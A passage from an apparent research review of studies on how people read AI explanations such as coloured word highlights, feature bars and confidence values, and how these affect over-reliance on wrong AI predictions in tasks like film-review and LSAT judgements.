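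The format alone may not have caused these differences. The highlights came from the first round, in which the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance and made explanations to fit them. The bar charts and texts came from the second round, which used a real model and SHAP. ChatGPT wrote the texts and added reasons of its own, although Spillner and colleagues say that all three displays contained the same information. In the sample text, for example, it added that a stable economy may have helped the student find part-time work. The ranges in the table are also very wide.

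The weak effect of highlights can be consistent with the complaints in the biography task. Spillner and colleagues' participants had studied the table and committed to an answer moments before the colours appeared. In the biography task, people saw the text and the colours together, and they often did not recognise cases they had judged earlier.

### Mistakes with highlighted sentences

Highlights can also mislead people who do read the coloured parts. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) asked 30 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees to decide whether a program had assigned the right topic, such as mortality, to medical abstracts. For 12 abstracts, participants were given only the text, the predicted topic and its definition. For another 12, they could also see the program's confidence and turn on highlighting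 for the sentences that had most influenced the program. Half the predicted topics were wrong.

The highlights used a single colour, with brighter shades for stronger evidence. If p is the program's estimate of the probability that a sentence belongs to the topic, the brightness was

max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5

which the researchers then rounded to one of five levels. A sentence with p = 0.9 had a brightness of 0.8, and one with p = 0.6 had a brightness of 0.2. Any sentence below 0.5 stayed uncoloured, so participants could not tell a sentence that counted against the topic from one that was merely irrelevant.

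In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed people some of their right and wrong decisions and asked for their reasons. Several mistakes involved the highlights:

- Some people agreed with a wrong topic because they saw a high confidence value and relevant keywords in the highlighted sentences. They did not check whether those sentences described the main subject of the research.
- Some ignored sentences without highlights that contained important information.
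- Twelve people thought that a brighter sentence contained more keywords, when a single strong keyword could be enough.

People also took keywords out of context when they had no highlights, though the highlights may have encouraged this mistake. For instance, a sentence about future research could mention a topic that the article did not study.

Overall, accuracy was 63% with the extra features and 60% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over-reliance, calculated from the published figures, was about 46% with the features and 48% without. But participants rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7 with the features and 3.7 without. Eleven said the highlights helped them work faster, yet the average time per abstract rose from 105 to 120 seconds when the features were available. The study cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the confidence values,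 because participants always had both or neither.

Twenty-five participants said they used the highlighted sentences to question the program's answer, and one took highlighted sentences that made no sense as confirmation that the program was wrong. Sixteen used the highlights to work out what they needed to learn. One, for example, noticed "plasma" in several brightly highlighted sentences and learned that the word often indicated haematology.

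### Reports of counting

A few participants described something like counting colours, although none of these studies measured whether people do this. In the income task, some of Chen and colleagues' participants noticed when about as many facts pointed towards a high income as away from it, which takes at least a rough count. They took this as a sign that the prediction was unreliable and didn't use it to choose an answer. Four of Qu and colleagues' participants formed a first impression from the number and brightness of the highlighted sentences. Another said that, when very unsure, they trusted the program if it showed high confidence and "lots of highlighted sentences".

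More recent work has added little direct evidence. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that red and green highlights encourage quick judgements based on whatever stands out. They inferred this from the design of the display and did not test whether anyone scanned or counted the highlights. Their 166 participants compared highlights with prose explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. Most preferred the prose, though a few valued the highlights for speed.

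In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 24 students thought aloud as they used a list of weights to predict an AI's answers about wines or mushrooms. Some multiplied and added only roughly, concentrating on the largest contributions. Others ignored the size of the weights and noted only whether each was positive or negative, then judged by eye how high the wine or mushroom scored on each attribute. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero, where a rough estimate is least reliable.

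*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), another study by the same researchers, contains the closest report of counting colours to reach an answer. Twenty students tried to predict an AI's answer from five facts about a case, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. In some sessions, each fact had a coloured bar. The bar's direction showed which of two answers the fact supported, and its length showed how strongly. One student chose an answer because "there is more blue" influence, which the researchers describe as approximating the total by counting. However, "more blue" could mean more blue bars or a greater total length of blue. Another student relied on a single "very large red bar".

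These students also had a different task from someone who wants to know whether the AI is right. They could not see the AI's answer and had to work it out, and adding up the bars is a sensible way to do that.

In a larger experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues collected predictions from 335 people and looked for the reasoning strategy that best matched each person's answers. Everyone who saw the coloured bars, except those who seemed to be guessing at random, best matched a strategy of adding up the weights. But the researchers did not include counting the bars of each colour as a possible strategy, and it would often give the same answers. Cases with one long red bar and three short blue ones could distinguish the two strategies.

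## Movie reviews with the share of each colour changed

People's accounts of scanning and counting do not establish that colours change their decisions. The closest thing to a test is a pair of film-review experiments in *Selective Explanations*, in which Lai and colleagues turned some of the coloured words grey and measured how often people still accepted the AI's mistakes. The experiments had a different purpose. Human explanations usually mention only the few causes that matter to the listener, and the researchers wanted AI explanations to do the same.

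### A second model that turns words grey

The AI was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The best models of the time got almost 95% of such reviews right. Lai and colleagues wanted a model that made more mistakes, so they trained theirs on only 200 reviews. It got 85.2% of the reviews held back for testing right. LIME then selected ten words in each review, and the display highlighted them in blue or red.

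The paper gives the example of a review with eight positive keywords and two negative ones, and treats the positive majority as the reason for a "positive" prediction. This ignores the size of the weights. Some participants received more exact instructions, which explained that darker shades meant stronger support and that the prediction depended on "which side receives more support". A participant could reasonably have taken this as advice to add up the colours.

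A second, much simpler model predicted whether a person would consider a word relevant to a review's sentiment. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features were 100 numbers per word from GloVe, a public resource that assigns similar numbers to words with similar uses. People supplied the examples of relevant words. Their opinions about irrelevant words were less reliable, because they tended to reject any word that went against a review's overall sentiment, even if its colour suited the word. The researchers therefore drew the examples of irrelevant words at random from those the person had not picked.

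If the second model classified one of LIME's ten words as irrelevant, the display showed it in grey. The AI's answer stayed the same, and readers could still see that the grey word had influenced it.

Greying out words can change which colour is more common. Suppose the AI wrongly calls a favourable review negative, and the display has four red words ("this", "and", "cast", "slow") and three blue ones ("superb", "joy", "fun"). Once "this", "and" and "cast" turn grey, one red word and three blue ones remain. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier programmed simulated users to do something similar. These users removed untrustworthy words from LIME's sum of word weights, and distrusted the prediction if the remaining weights gave a different answer. With greying, the words are removed for readers, who must then add up the rest themselves.

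### The same twenty reviews for everyone

Each participant judged 20 reviews while seeing the AI's answer and the highlights. Half the reviews were favourable, and the AI was wrong on ten of the 20. At its normal accuracy, it would have been wrong on about three, too few to measure over-reliance usefully.

Study 1 had 118 participants in three groups. The control group saw LIME's original highlights. Each person in the other two groups first worked through ten other reviews to train a personal version of the second model. One of these groups wrote down words they considered important, and the other agreed or disagreed with each word the AI had highlighted.

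The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in accuracy, agreement with the AI or over-reliance. If anything, the group that wrote down words did slightly worse than the control group. Its members supplied only 11.1 different words each on average, while those who reacted to the AI's highlights approved 51.9. None of the ten words the writing group chose most often suggested a negative review, and its members' personal models frequently greyed out "best" and "like". The words that the other group's models greyed out most often included "this" and "movie" but also, mistakenly, "bad", "not" and "no".

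The results also depended on the particular reviews used, because Lai and colleagues showed everyone the same 20 to reduce random variation. Participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of them. Selective highlights reduced errors on those two but increased them on others, so the researchers advised caution about the results for accuracy and reliance.

In another review, the writer praised Deanna Durbin's singing and the AI wrongly answered "negative". The paper shows two participants' screens, where "This" and "to" were still red for the one who had written down words but grey for the one who had reacted to the AI's highlights. People who had written down words made more mistakes on this review. This fits the idea that red words led them towards the wrong answer, but it is only one review, which the researchers picked out afterwards.

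### A fresh sample for each person

Study 2 had 161 participants in four groups, none of whom supplied input. The researchers trained one model on the majority opinions of the Study 1 participants who had reacted to highlights, and used it for everyone. Two groups judged randomly drawn reviews, and the AI was again wrong on half of them. One group saw the original highlights, and the other saw the irrelevant words in grey.

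| Random reviews | Original highlights | Irrelevant words in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI, all reviews | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The figures for agreement when the AI was right follow from the two rates around them, because the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews. Lai and colleagues report that the other three differences were statistically significant. About nine tenths of the gain in accuracy came from people rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they did not simply become more sceptical.

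The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would be about 88.0% with the original highlights and 91.2% with greying, a gain of 3.2 points instead of 7.2.

Greying also changed the balance of colours. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. If 36 highlighted words supported the true answer and 64 opposed it, greying 17 of the 64 would produce about the same rise. When the AI was right, the share rose only from 77.7% to 79.2%.

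The remaining two groups repeated the comparison on the 20 reviews from Study 1. Greying again made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, and the trend was slightly negative, even though the colours in these reviews had also shifted towards the true answer when the AI was wrong. This counts against a simple link between colour share and reliance. However, this fixed set of reviews may have been too unusual, and the groups of about 40 people too small, to detect a modest effect.

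Later work has done little to settle the matter. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested explanations that mention only a few causes of a decision such as a loan refusal. Opinions of these explanations varied with the person and the situation, but the study collected ratings of written scenarios and did not measure reliance. The paper also summarises Lai and colleagues' work as evidence that letting users contribute to explanations reduces over-reliance, but in that work over-reliance fell only in a group whose members had contributed nothing.

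### Participants compared with a pure colour counter

A pure counter ignores the text and always answers with the majority colour. The next table compares participants with two pure counters and with someone who always accepts the AI's answer, on reviews where the AI is wrong half the time. The match rates for the counters are assumptions.

| | Accuracy | Agreement when the AI is right | Over-reliance |
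|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Counter, majority matches 95% of all the AI's answers | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Counter, majority matches 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones | 62.5% | 95% | 70% |
| Participants, original highlights | 74.6% | 93.6% | 44.4% |
| Participants, irrelevant words in grey | 81.8% | 95.1% | 31.5% |

Participants closely resembled the counters when the AI was right but hardly at all when it was wrong, so most of them must have done more than count, probably by reading the review. Some may still have counted. If a counter accepts 95% of the AI's errors, counters could make up at most 47% of the group with original highlights, and only if nobody else ever accepted a wrong answer. The real proportion is probably much lower, because people can also accept a wrong answer when they misread a review or simply trust the AI. The study had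 no group without highlights or without the AI to show how often that happens.

Lai and colleagues published average colour shares but not the shares in each review, so counting alone could still explain the over-reliance of 44.4%. For that to happen, the AI's colour would have to be in the minority in 55.6% of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Since that colour covered 64.1% of the highlighted words on average, it would have to cover just under half of them in those reviews and about 82% in the rest. Such a neat split is possible but seems unlikely.

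Greying is also unlikely to have helped by changing which colour was in the majority. On average, the true answer's colour was still a minority after greying, at 43.5%. Greying may have switched the majority to the true answer's colour in some reviews, but if three in ten people were pure counters and nobody else changed their behaviour, it would have had to do so in 43% of the AI's errors to lower over-reliance by 12.9 points.

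### The size of the majority

The AI's colour had a bigger average lead when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so the size of the lead gives some warning of a mistake. Someone who checks only which colour is ahead misses this warning and, in a typical review, would get the AI's answer whether the AI was right or wrong. Greying widened the difference. The average share of the AI's colour rose from 77.7% to 79.2% when the AI was right and fell from 64.1% to 56.5% when it was wrong.

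Participants may have noticed when the colours were more evenly split and read those reviews more carefully. There is no direct evidence of this, and people in Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies made almost no use of evenly balanced weights.

A near-even split between the colours is also a weaker warning in ordinary use, where the AI makes fewer errors. If such splits were as common in these film reviews as balanced weights were in Chen and colleagues' sample, a near-even split would mean a 75% chance of an AI error in the balanced test but only a 34% chance at the model's normal accuracy.

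### Ten words in one colour or two

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of hue in a different task. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes by writers who had imagined their stay. All 480 participants first studied written guidelines and worked through examples. With no further help, they were right about 60% of the time. Highlighting the ten most important words in shades of blue did not significantly improve accuracy. Using green for those associated with genuine reviews and red for those associated with fakes raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the AI's answer did not significantly improve it further.

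These people clearly used the colours to decide, and they could do so without seeing the AI's answer. However, they may not have counted the highlights of each colour. They may instead have learned from individual highlights, such as a red one on "Chicago", a word few readers would guess is a sign of a fake review. People have less to learn from highlights in film reviews, because most already know that "superb" is praise.

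The model was right on 86.3% of the reviews. If the majority colour matched 95% of the model's answers, a participant who always followed the majority colour would have scored about 83%. Participants scored well below that, which suggests that many of them did not count the colours or did not trust the result.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a single colour in the same task because two would have revealed the AI's answer. One of their participants reported a kind of word counting. After seeing "my" highlighted many times in a fake review during training, this person judged the reviews with the most "My's" and "I's" to be fake.

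The same study gives reason for caution about any effect of highlights, because even highlights on randomly chosen words led participants to agree with the AI significantly more often than its answer alone did. When participants could see the AI's answer, they followed it 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones.

### How to isolate the effect of colour

Lai and colleagues infer that the larger share of words for the true answer "could have contributed" to the fall in over-reliance. They also suggest that the review's content and keywords may matter more than the pattern of colours. Greying changed several things at once. With fewer distracting words in colour, readers may have paid more attention to the informative ones. The grey words may also have served as a warning, since a reader who sees that the AI relied on "this" and "to" has good reason to doubt it.

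If colour share matters, over-reliance should have dropped most for the reviews whose colours changed most. The researchers could first check this in their existing data.

A new experiment could vary the share of each colour independently of how relevant the grey words are. The percentages below are the average shares that Lai and colleagues measured when the AI was wrong.

| Words turned grey | Share of the AI's colour | Are the grey words irrelevant? |
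|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | No grey words |
| Irrelevant words, as in Study 2 | 56% | Yes |
| Irrelevant words, in equal proportion from each colour | 64% | Yes |
| Words chosen without regard to relevance, mostly in the AI's colour | 56% | Mostly not |

If only the share matters, over-reliance should fall equally in the second and fourth rows and stay the same in the third. If only the removal of irrelevant words matters, it should fall in the second and third rows but not in the fourth. Every group would also need to see reviews that the AI got right, to show whether people had become better at spotting its errors or just more doubtful of it in general. Showing the AI's answer first and the highlights afterwards, as Cohen and colleagues did with other explanations, would separate the effect of the colours from that of the answer.

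Researchers could test more directly whether people just count the words in each colour by adapting a control from *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which compares real prose explanations with ones written for a different case. In a task about the size of a model's errors, accuracy was 47.9% with the real explanation, 45.8% with the mismatched one and 45.0% with no explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. A version for highlights would keep the same ten words and the same number in each colour, but shuffle the colours among them. People who only count colours would give the same answers as before, while people who read the words would see "superb" in red and "dull" in blue and have reason to ignore the colours.

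A similar change could show whether people respond to which colour has the majority or to how large that majority is. Reducing the share of the AI's colour from 55% to 45% reverses the majority, while reducing it from 75% to 65% does not. Someone who notes only which colour is ahead would change their answer only in the first case.

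## Reviews, law-school questions and biographies when the AI is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or LSAT questions with an AI's help. Their study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included a group that saw the AI's answer without highlights, which Lai and colleagues' film-review experiments lacked. On all three tasks, people who also saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

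### Gains that copying can explain

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that the AI alone would usually have been more accurate than the two together. The table gives three of their examples.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | Blind copying that would give the same result |
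|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% of cases |
| Guessing incomes | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% of cases |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% of cases |

The last column assumes that people copy the AI in a randomly chosen share c of cases and judge the rest as well as they do alone. If h is a person's own accuracy and a is the AI's, the result is

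accuracy = h + c(a − h)

People in these studies may have done more than copy the AI blindly, but their scores aren't evidence of it. Explanations could have raised accuracy by persuading people to copy an AI that was more accurate than they were more often. Complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is still rare. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

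Bansal and colleagues therefore gave participants an AI about as accurate as unaided people, so copying its answers at random could gain them almost nothing. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI was right on 42 of each (84%), close to the 87% and 85% that unaided people had scored in pilot studies. On 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65%, and people in a pilot had scored 67%. Participants who judged reviews could also earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by accepting every AI answer.

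In the main study, people's unaided accuracy matched the AI's less closely. Unaided participants scored 82% on the beer reviews. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beyond AI advice* and put unaided accuracy on the book reviews at 88%, four points above the AI's.

### One colour or two

Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The displays differed in what they added.

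| Display | Added to the answer and confidence |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | Nothing |
| One colour | Highlights on words that supported the AI's answer |
| Two colours | Highlights on words for each answer, in different colours |
| Adaptive | One colour when the AI was confident, two when it was less confident |

The researchers used LIME to choose which words to highlight in the reviews, and coloured each highlight to match the button for the answer it supported. For the LSAT questions, they used short prose explanations because highlights cannot show that two arguments contradict each other. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones.

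Readers who count colours cannot catch an error in the one-colour display, because it uses only the colour of the AI's answer. The two-colour display also shows some evidence against that answer. In one case, the AI wrongly called a book review positive. The researchers point out that a reader who saw only the positive opening sentence highlighted could easily have stopped there and missed the negative ending.

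In a pilot study of beer reviews, one-colour highlights made people slightly more accurate than seeing only the AI's confidence when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. The harm was smaller with two colours, though people did better overall with one. In an attempt to get the benefits of both, the adaptive display switched to two colours when the AI's confidence fell below the median (about 89%). On both sets of reviews, the AI was wrong on 1 of the 25 answers above that level and 7 of the 25 below it, so a second colour meant a 28% chance of error instead of 4%.

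### Accuracy with and without explanations

On beer reviews, people scored 0.82 alone and the AI scored 0.84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 0.89, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Those who also saw one-colour highlights scored 0.88, which was not a statistically significant difference. Showing the AI's answer and confidence also produced complementary performance on the other two tasks, raising people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT. Adding explanations again made no statistically significant difference.

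Highlighting in one colour did no better or worse than highlighting in two on any task. The adaptive display did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence alone, even when a researcher, rather than LIME, picked the highlighted phrases. People preferred the hand-picked phrases, though, and 53% of participants in the beer-review task found those explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's.

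The adaptive display made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but this alone was not enough to improve their accuracy. Below the threshold, the AI was right on 18 reviews and wrong on 7, so someone who became equally doubtful of all 25 answers would have lost more right answers than they gained. To benefit, people had to reduce their agreement with the wrong answers at least 18/7 (about 2.6) times as much as their agreement with the right ones. Readers can take a second colour as a warning to be careful, but they still have to work out which answers to reject.

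### Eight errors in fifty reviews

On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall scores don't show. Each beer review had only two possible answers, so the lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that highlights increased over-reliance on the AI in that task.

Overall accuracy barely reflects this because the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on only 8. A gain of one percentage point where the AI was right cancels a loss of 5.25 points where it was wrong.

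When the AI was wrong about a book review, participants who saw one-colour highlights were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these wrong answers and so learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right. One who judged book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers. Another, who judged beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then "just switched to going with Marvin's [the AI's] recommendation every time". In a sample of comments, 30% of book participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

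This explanation is incomplete. People who saw only the AI's confidence judged the same books and received the same feedback, so they had the same chance to learn. The explanation therefore requires that highlights made the errors more obvious, which the researchers did not test. They also write that the AI's errors on books overlapped strongly with people's own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people could spot them.

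The small number of AI errors is another reason for caution. Everyone saw the same eight wrong answers in each set of reviews, and the LSAT questions had only seven. Accuracy could rise by an average of five percentage points across eight reviews because it rose by 40 points on just one of them. As with Lai and colleagues' fixed set of film reviews, the result may depend on a few unusual texts.

### Speed-reading and confidence thresholds

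The researchers asked participants how they had used the AI's information and coded 409 of the replies. Among those who mentioned explanations, 27% on the beer review task and 32% on the book review task said the highlights helped them read faster. About 17% on the two review tasks said they had used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, but only 2% said this on the LSAT, where checking takes more work. These figures are self-reported, and the study did not compare the error rates of those who skimmed and those who checked.

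Other participants used the AI's confidence as a shortcut. Ninety people mentioned it, and 24 of them described a threshold. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." The average threshold was 83% for beer reviews, 89% for books and 90% for the LSAT, although one participant's was as low as 65%.

A confidence threshold resembles a colour count in that nobody has to read the text to apply it. But it can work much better. Suppose someone accepts the AI's 25 most confident answers on the beer reviews and judges the other 25 alone, with the average unaided accuracy of 82%. Their score is

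(24 + 25 × 0.82) / 50 = 0.89

This is what people who saw only the confidence values scored. It shows that complementary performance needs no insight into the AI's reasoning. It does not prove that they used a threshold, and reviews that are difficult for the AI may also be difficult for people. The imaginary person would accept one of the AI's eight errors because of the threshold and, on average, make the same mistake as the AI on about 1.3 of the other seven. That is an over-reliance of about 28%, far below the 95% of the colour counter, who matches nearly all of the AI's answers.

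The threshold works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to use separate reviews to correct their model's confidence values, which originally predicted its accuracy poorly. Cohen and colleagues showed students ChatGPT-5's probabilities for each LSAT answer, but these were often very high for wrong answers. Students scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone.

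The same researchers had more success with visual puzzles and a different model. Students who saw that model's probabilities scored 60.5%. After the experiment, the researchers calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Nobody has shown that students would apply such a rule themselves.

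### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Bansal and colleagues' reviews came from the same collections as the AI's training data, but in practice AI tools are often used on cases unlike their training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how people respond to such cases. Two of their tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third used the same five professions as Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study of biographies.

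The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving part of the data out of training. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model from biographies of at least 281 characters. For each task, 1,296 people judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how accurate unaided people and the AI were on the cases the unaided group saw.

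| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had six groups of 216 people. One group had no AI help, two saw AI explanations during practice but had no AI help afterwards, and three saw the AI's answer and coloured facts or words while making their decisions. The researchers counted any match between a person's answer and the AI's as agreement, even if the person could not see the AI's answer. The next table lists the statistically significant changes from familiar to unfamiliar cases.

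| | Pretrial violations | Reoffending | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | Fell in all six groups | Fell in four groups | Rose in one group |
| Agreement when the AI was right | Fell in five groups | No change | Rose in five groups |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | Fell in all six groups | Fell in three groups | Changed only in the group without AI help |

The evidence that people noticed the criminal-justice models had become less reliable, and learned to reject their bad advice, is weaker than it appears from the table. Agreement with wrong pretrial answers fell even among people who never saw an AI answer or explanation, so at least some of the change came from the cases themselves. In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong answers fell in three groups, two of which could not see the AI's answers when they decided.

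The result for biographies looks worse for users, because the AI became less accurate and people did not agree with it any less. If people had treated right and wrong answers as before, agreement would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, because the AI's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points and people agreed with right answers about 20 points more often than with wrong ones. Instead, agreement rose significantly in the group that saw ordinary highlights in both practice and the main task. The increase came mainly from right answers, so it is not evidence of greater over-reliance.

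Even if people's over-reliance stays the same, it can do more damage when the AI gets worse. The AI's error rate on biographies rose from 15.9% to 23.4%, so people who accepted the same share of its errors would accept 47% more of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar biographies were too short for people to feel sure of the answer, so they turned to the AI. With longer biographies, people may have felt confident enough to overrule it even when it was right. This is plausible, but other results in the study count against it. People working without the AI were significantly more accurate on the short biographies. They also matched more of the AI's right answers without seeing them, so reliance on the AI cannot explain those matches. The short biographies may have been easier for people.

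People can feel unsure of an answer they get right, so the researchers' explanation could still account for part of the rise among those who saw highlights. The highlights may also have had more influence on how people read the short texts, though the study did not test this. The display highlighted ten words, which would cover about a fifth of a biography just under the 281-character limit but much less of a long one.

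### Sliders and removable words

Liu and colleagues also let some participants experiment with the AI, hoping this would help them find faults in its reasoning. In the criminal-justice tasks, participants could change a fact such as a defendant's age and see whether the prediction changed. In the biography task, they could delete words, choose how many to highlight and look up the weight of any word.

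Interactive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. People who had them accepted about as many wrong answers as those with ordinary highlights, and were no more accurate. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive explanations throughout had the highest over-reliance of the six groups, although it was not significantly higher than with ordinary highlights. The clearer difference was that people who could see the AI's answers generally gave the same wrong answers as the AI more often than people who could not, whatever kind of explanation they had.

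Participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. More of them found the AI's help useful in the criminal-justice tasks, so their opinions would have been a misleading measure of its value. In a pilot, some people hardly used the controls. One commented, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

Interactive explanations may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong facts. When asked which facts had most influenced their decisions, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. They were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three facts most closely related to pretrial violations. Liu and colleagues worry that experimenting with the AI could reinforce people's biases. However, they treat this finding as preliminary,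 and race was one of the three best predictors in the reoffending data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Mishra and colleagues write that Bansal and colleagues found explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice. This summary leaves out the book reviews. Results from recent studies are also mixed. They often show that explanations help people accept right answers, but they do not consistently show that people accept more wrong ones.

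The closest thing to a replication is Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, in which another group of students read the prose explanations from the 2021 study.

| Display | Agreement when the AI was right | AI errors that students corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the 2021 explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

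In this study, students shown either kind of explanation corrected more of the AI's errors, the opposite of the 2021 result. However, each group had only 20 students, and the modest gains with the 2021 explanations could be due to chance. The comparison group also saw no confidence value, unlike Bansal and colleagues' comparison group. The 72.5% was higher than the AI's 60%, but it cannot count as complementary performance because no group worked without the AI.

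Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles produced a result closer to the original one. Students who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate for any display. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. Overall, the difference in error correction between displays narrowly missed statistical significance. Verbal explanations may suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but the two experiments also used different AI models.

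*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a display similar to the adaptive one. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its answer, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

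Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, partly because people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. But people's accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, whereas it did with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews. The smaller gain on questions the AI got wrong, if it is real, still accounts for about a third of the overall improvement, because the AI was wrong on most of these questions.

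The AI's answer may sometimes do more harm than the explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence caused over-reliance, but showing only search results and selected evidence did not. Adding a confidence value may therefore not always be harmless, although it had worked well for beer reviews.

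Berger and colleagues examined ten sets of data, including the beer and book reviews, to see whether people's problem was accepting too much advice or failing to tell good advice from bad. They used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating those abilities. If H is the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing with it, and F is the share of wrong advice, then

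d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and adopting 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice gives a d′ of about 1. A positive c means that people tend to keep their own answer. Across the ten datasets, people adopted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They were poor at telling the two apart, but on the whole they took too little advice.

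The researchers then looked at 16 displays with explanations, eight of them from Bansal and colleagues' reviews. They found that, overall, explanations did not reliably make people better at judging advice or more willing to take it.

Complementary performance may also become harder to achieve as models improve. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions in Xu and colleagues' wider set. Using the confidence of the AI and of people to choose between their answers gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer, and was no better than chance on tests of detecting deception.

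## How word length, position and neighbouring colours distort the reading of highlights

Someone who studies every highlight can still misjudge how much each word mattered to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people coloured sentences and asked how important one word had been to an AI. Stronger colours led to higher ratings, as intended, but ratings also depended on things the colours did not encode, such as the word's length.

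### Random shades of red

Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, presented as the input to an AI that judges sentiment. A stronger red behind a word meant the word had influenced the AI more. Participants rated one word per sentence from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important").

The researchers gave each word a random shade instead of using colours produced by an AI, and drew new shades for every participant. Long words were therefore no more likely to be dark than short ones, so any tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the readers.

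A random shade has no correct rating. A medium red, for example, could reasonably be a 3 or a 5. The researchers could not count mistakes, so they instead tested whether people rated the same shade differently depending on the word and the sentence around it.

### Separating shade from word length

They analysed 7,442 ratings with a generalised additive mixed model, a statistical method that estimates a separate curve for each factor. In simplified form, the importance that a person sees in a word is

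score = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + f₄(sentences already seen) + … + the person's own tendency

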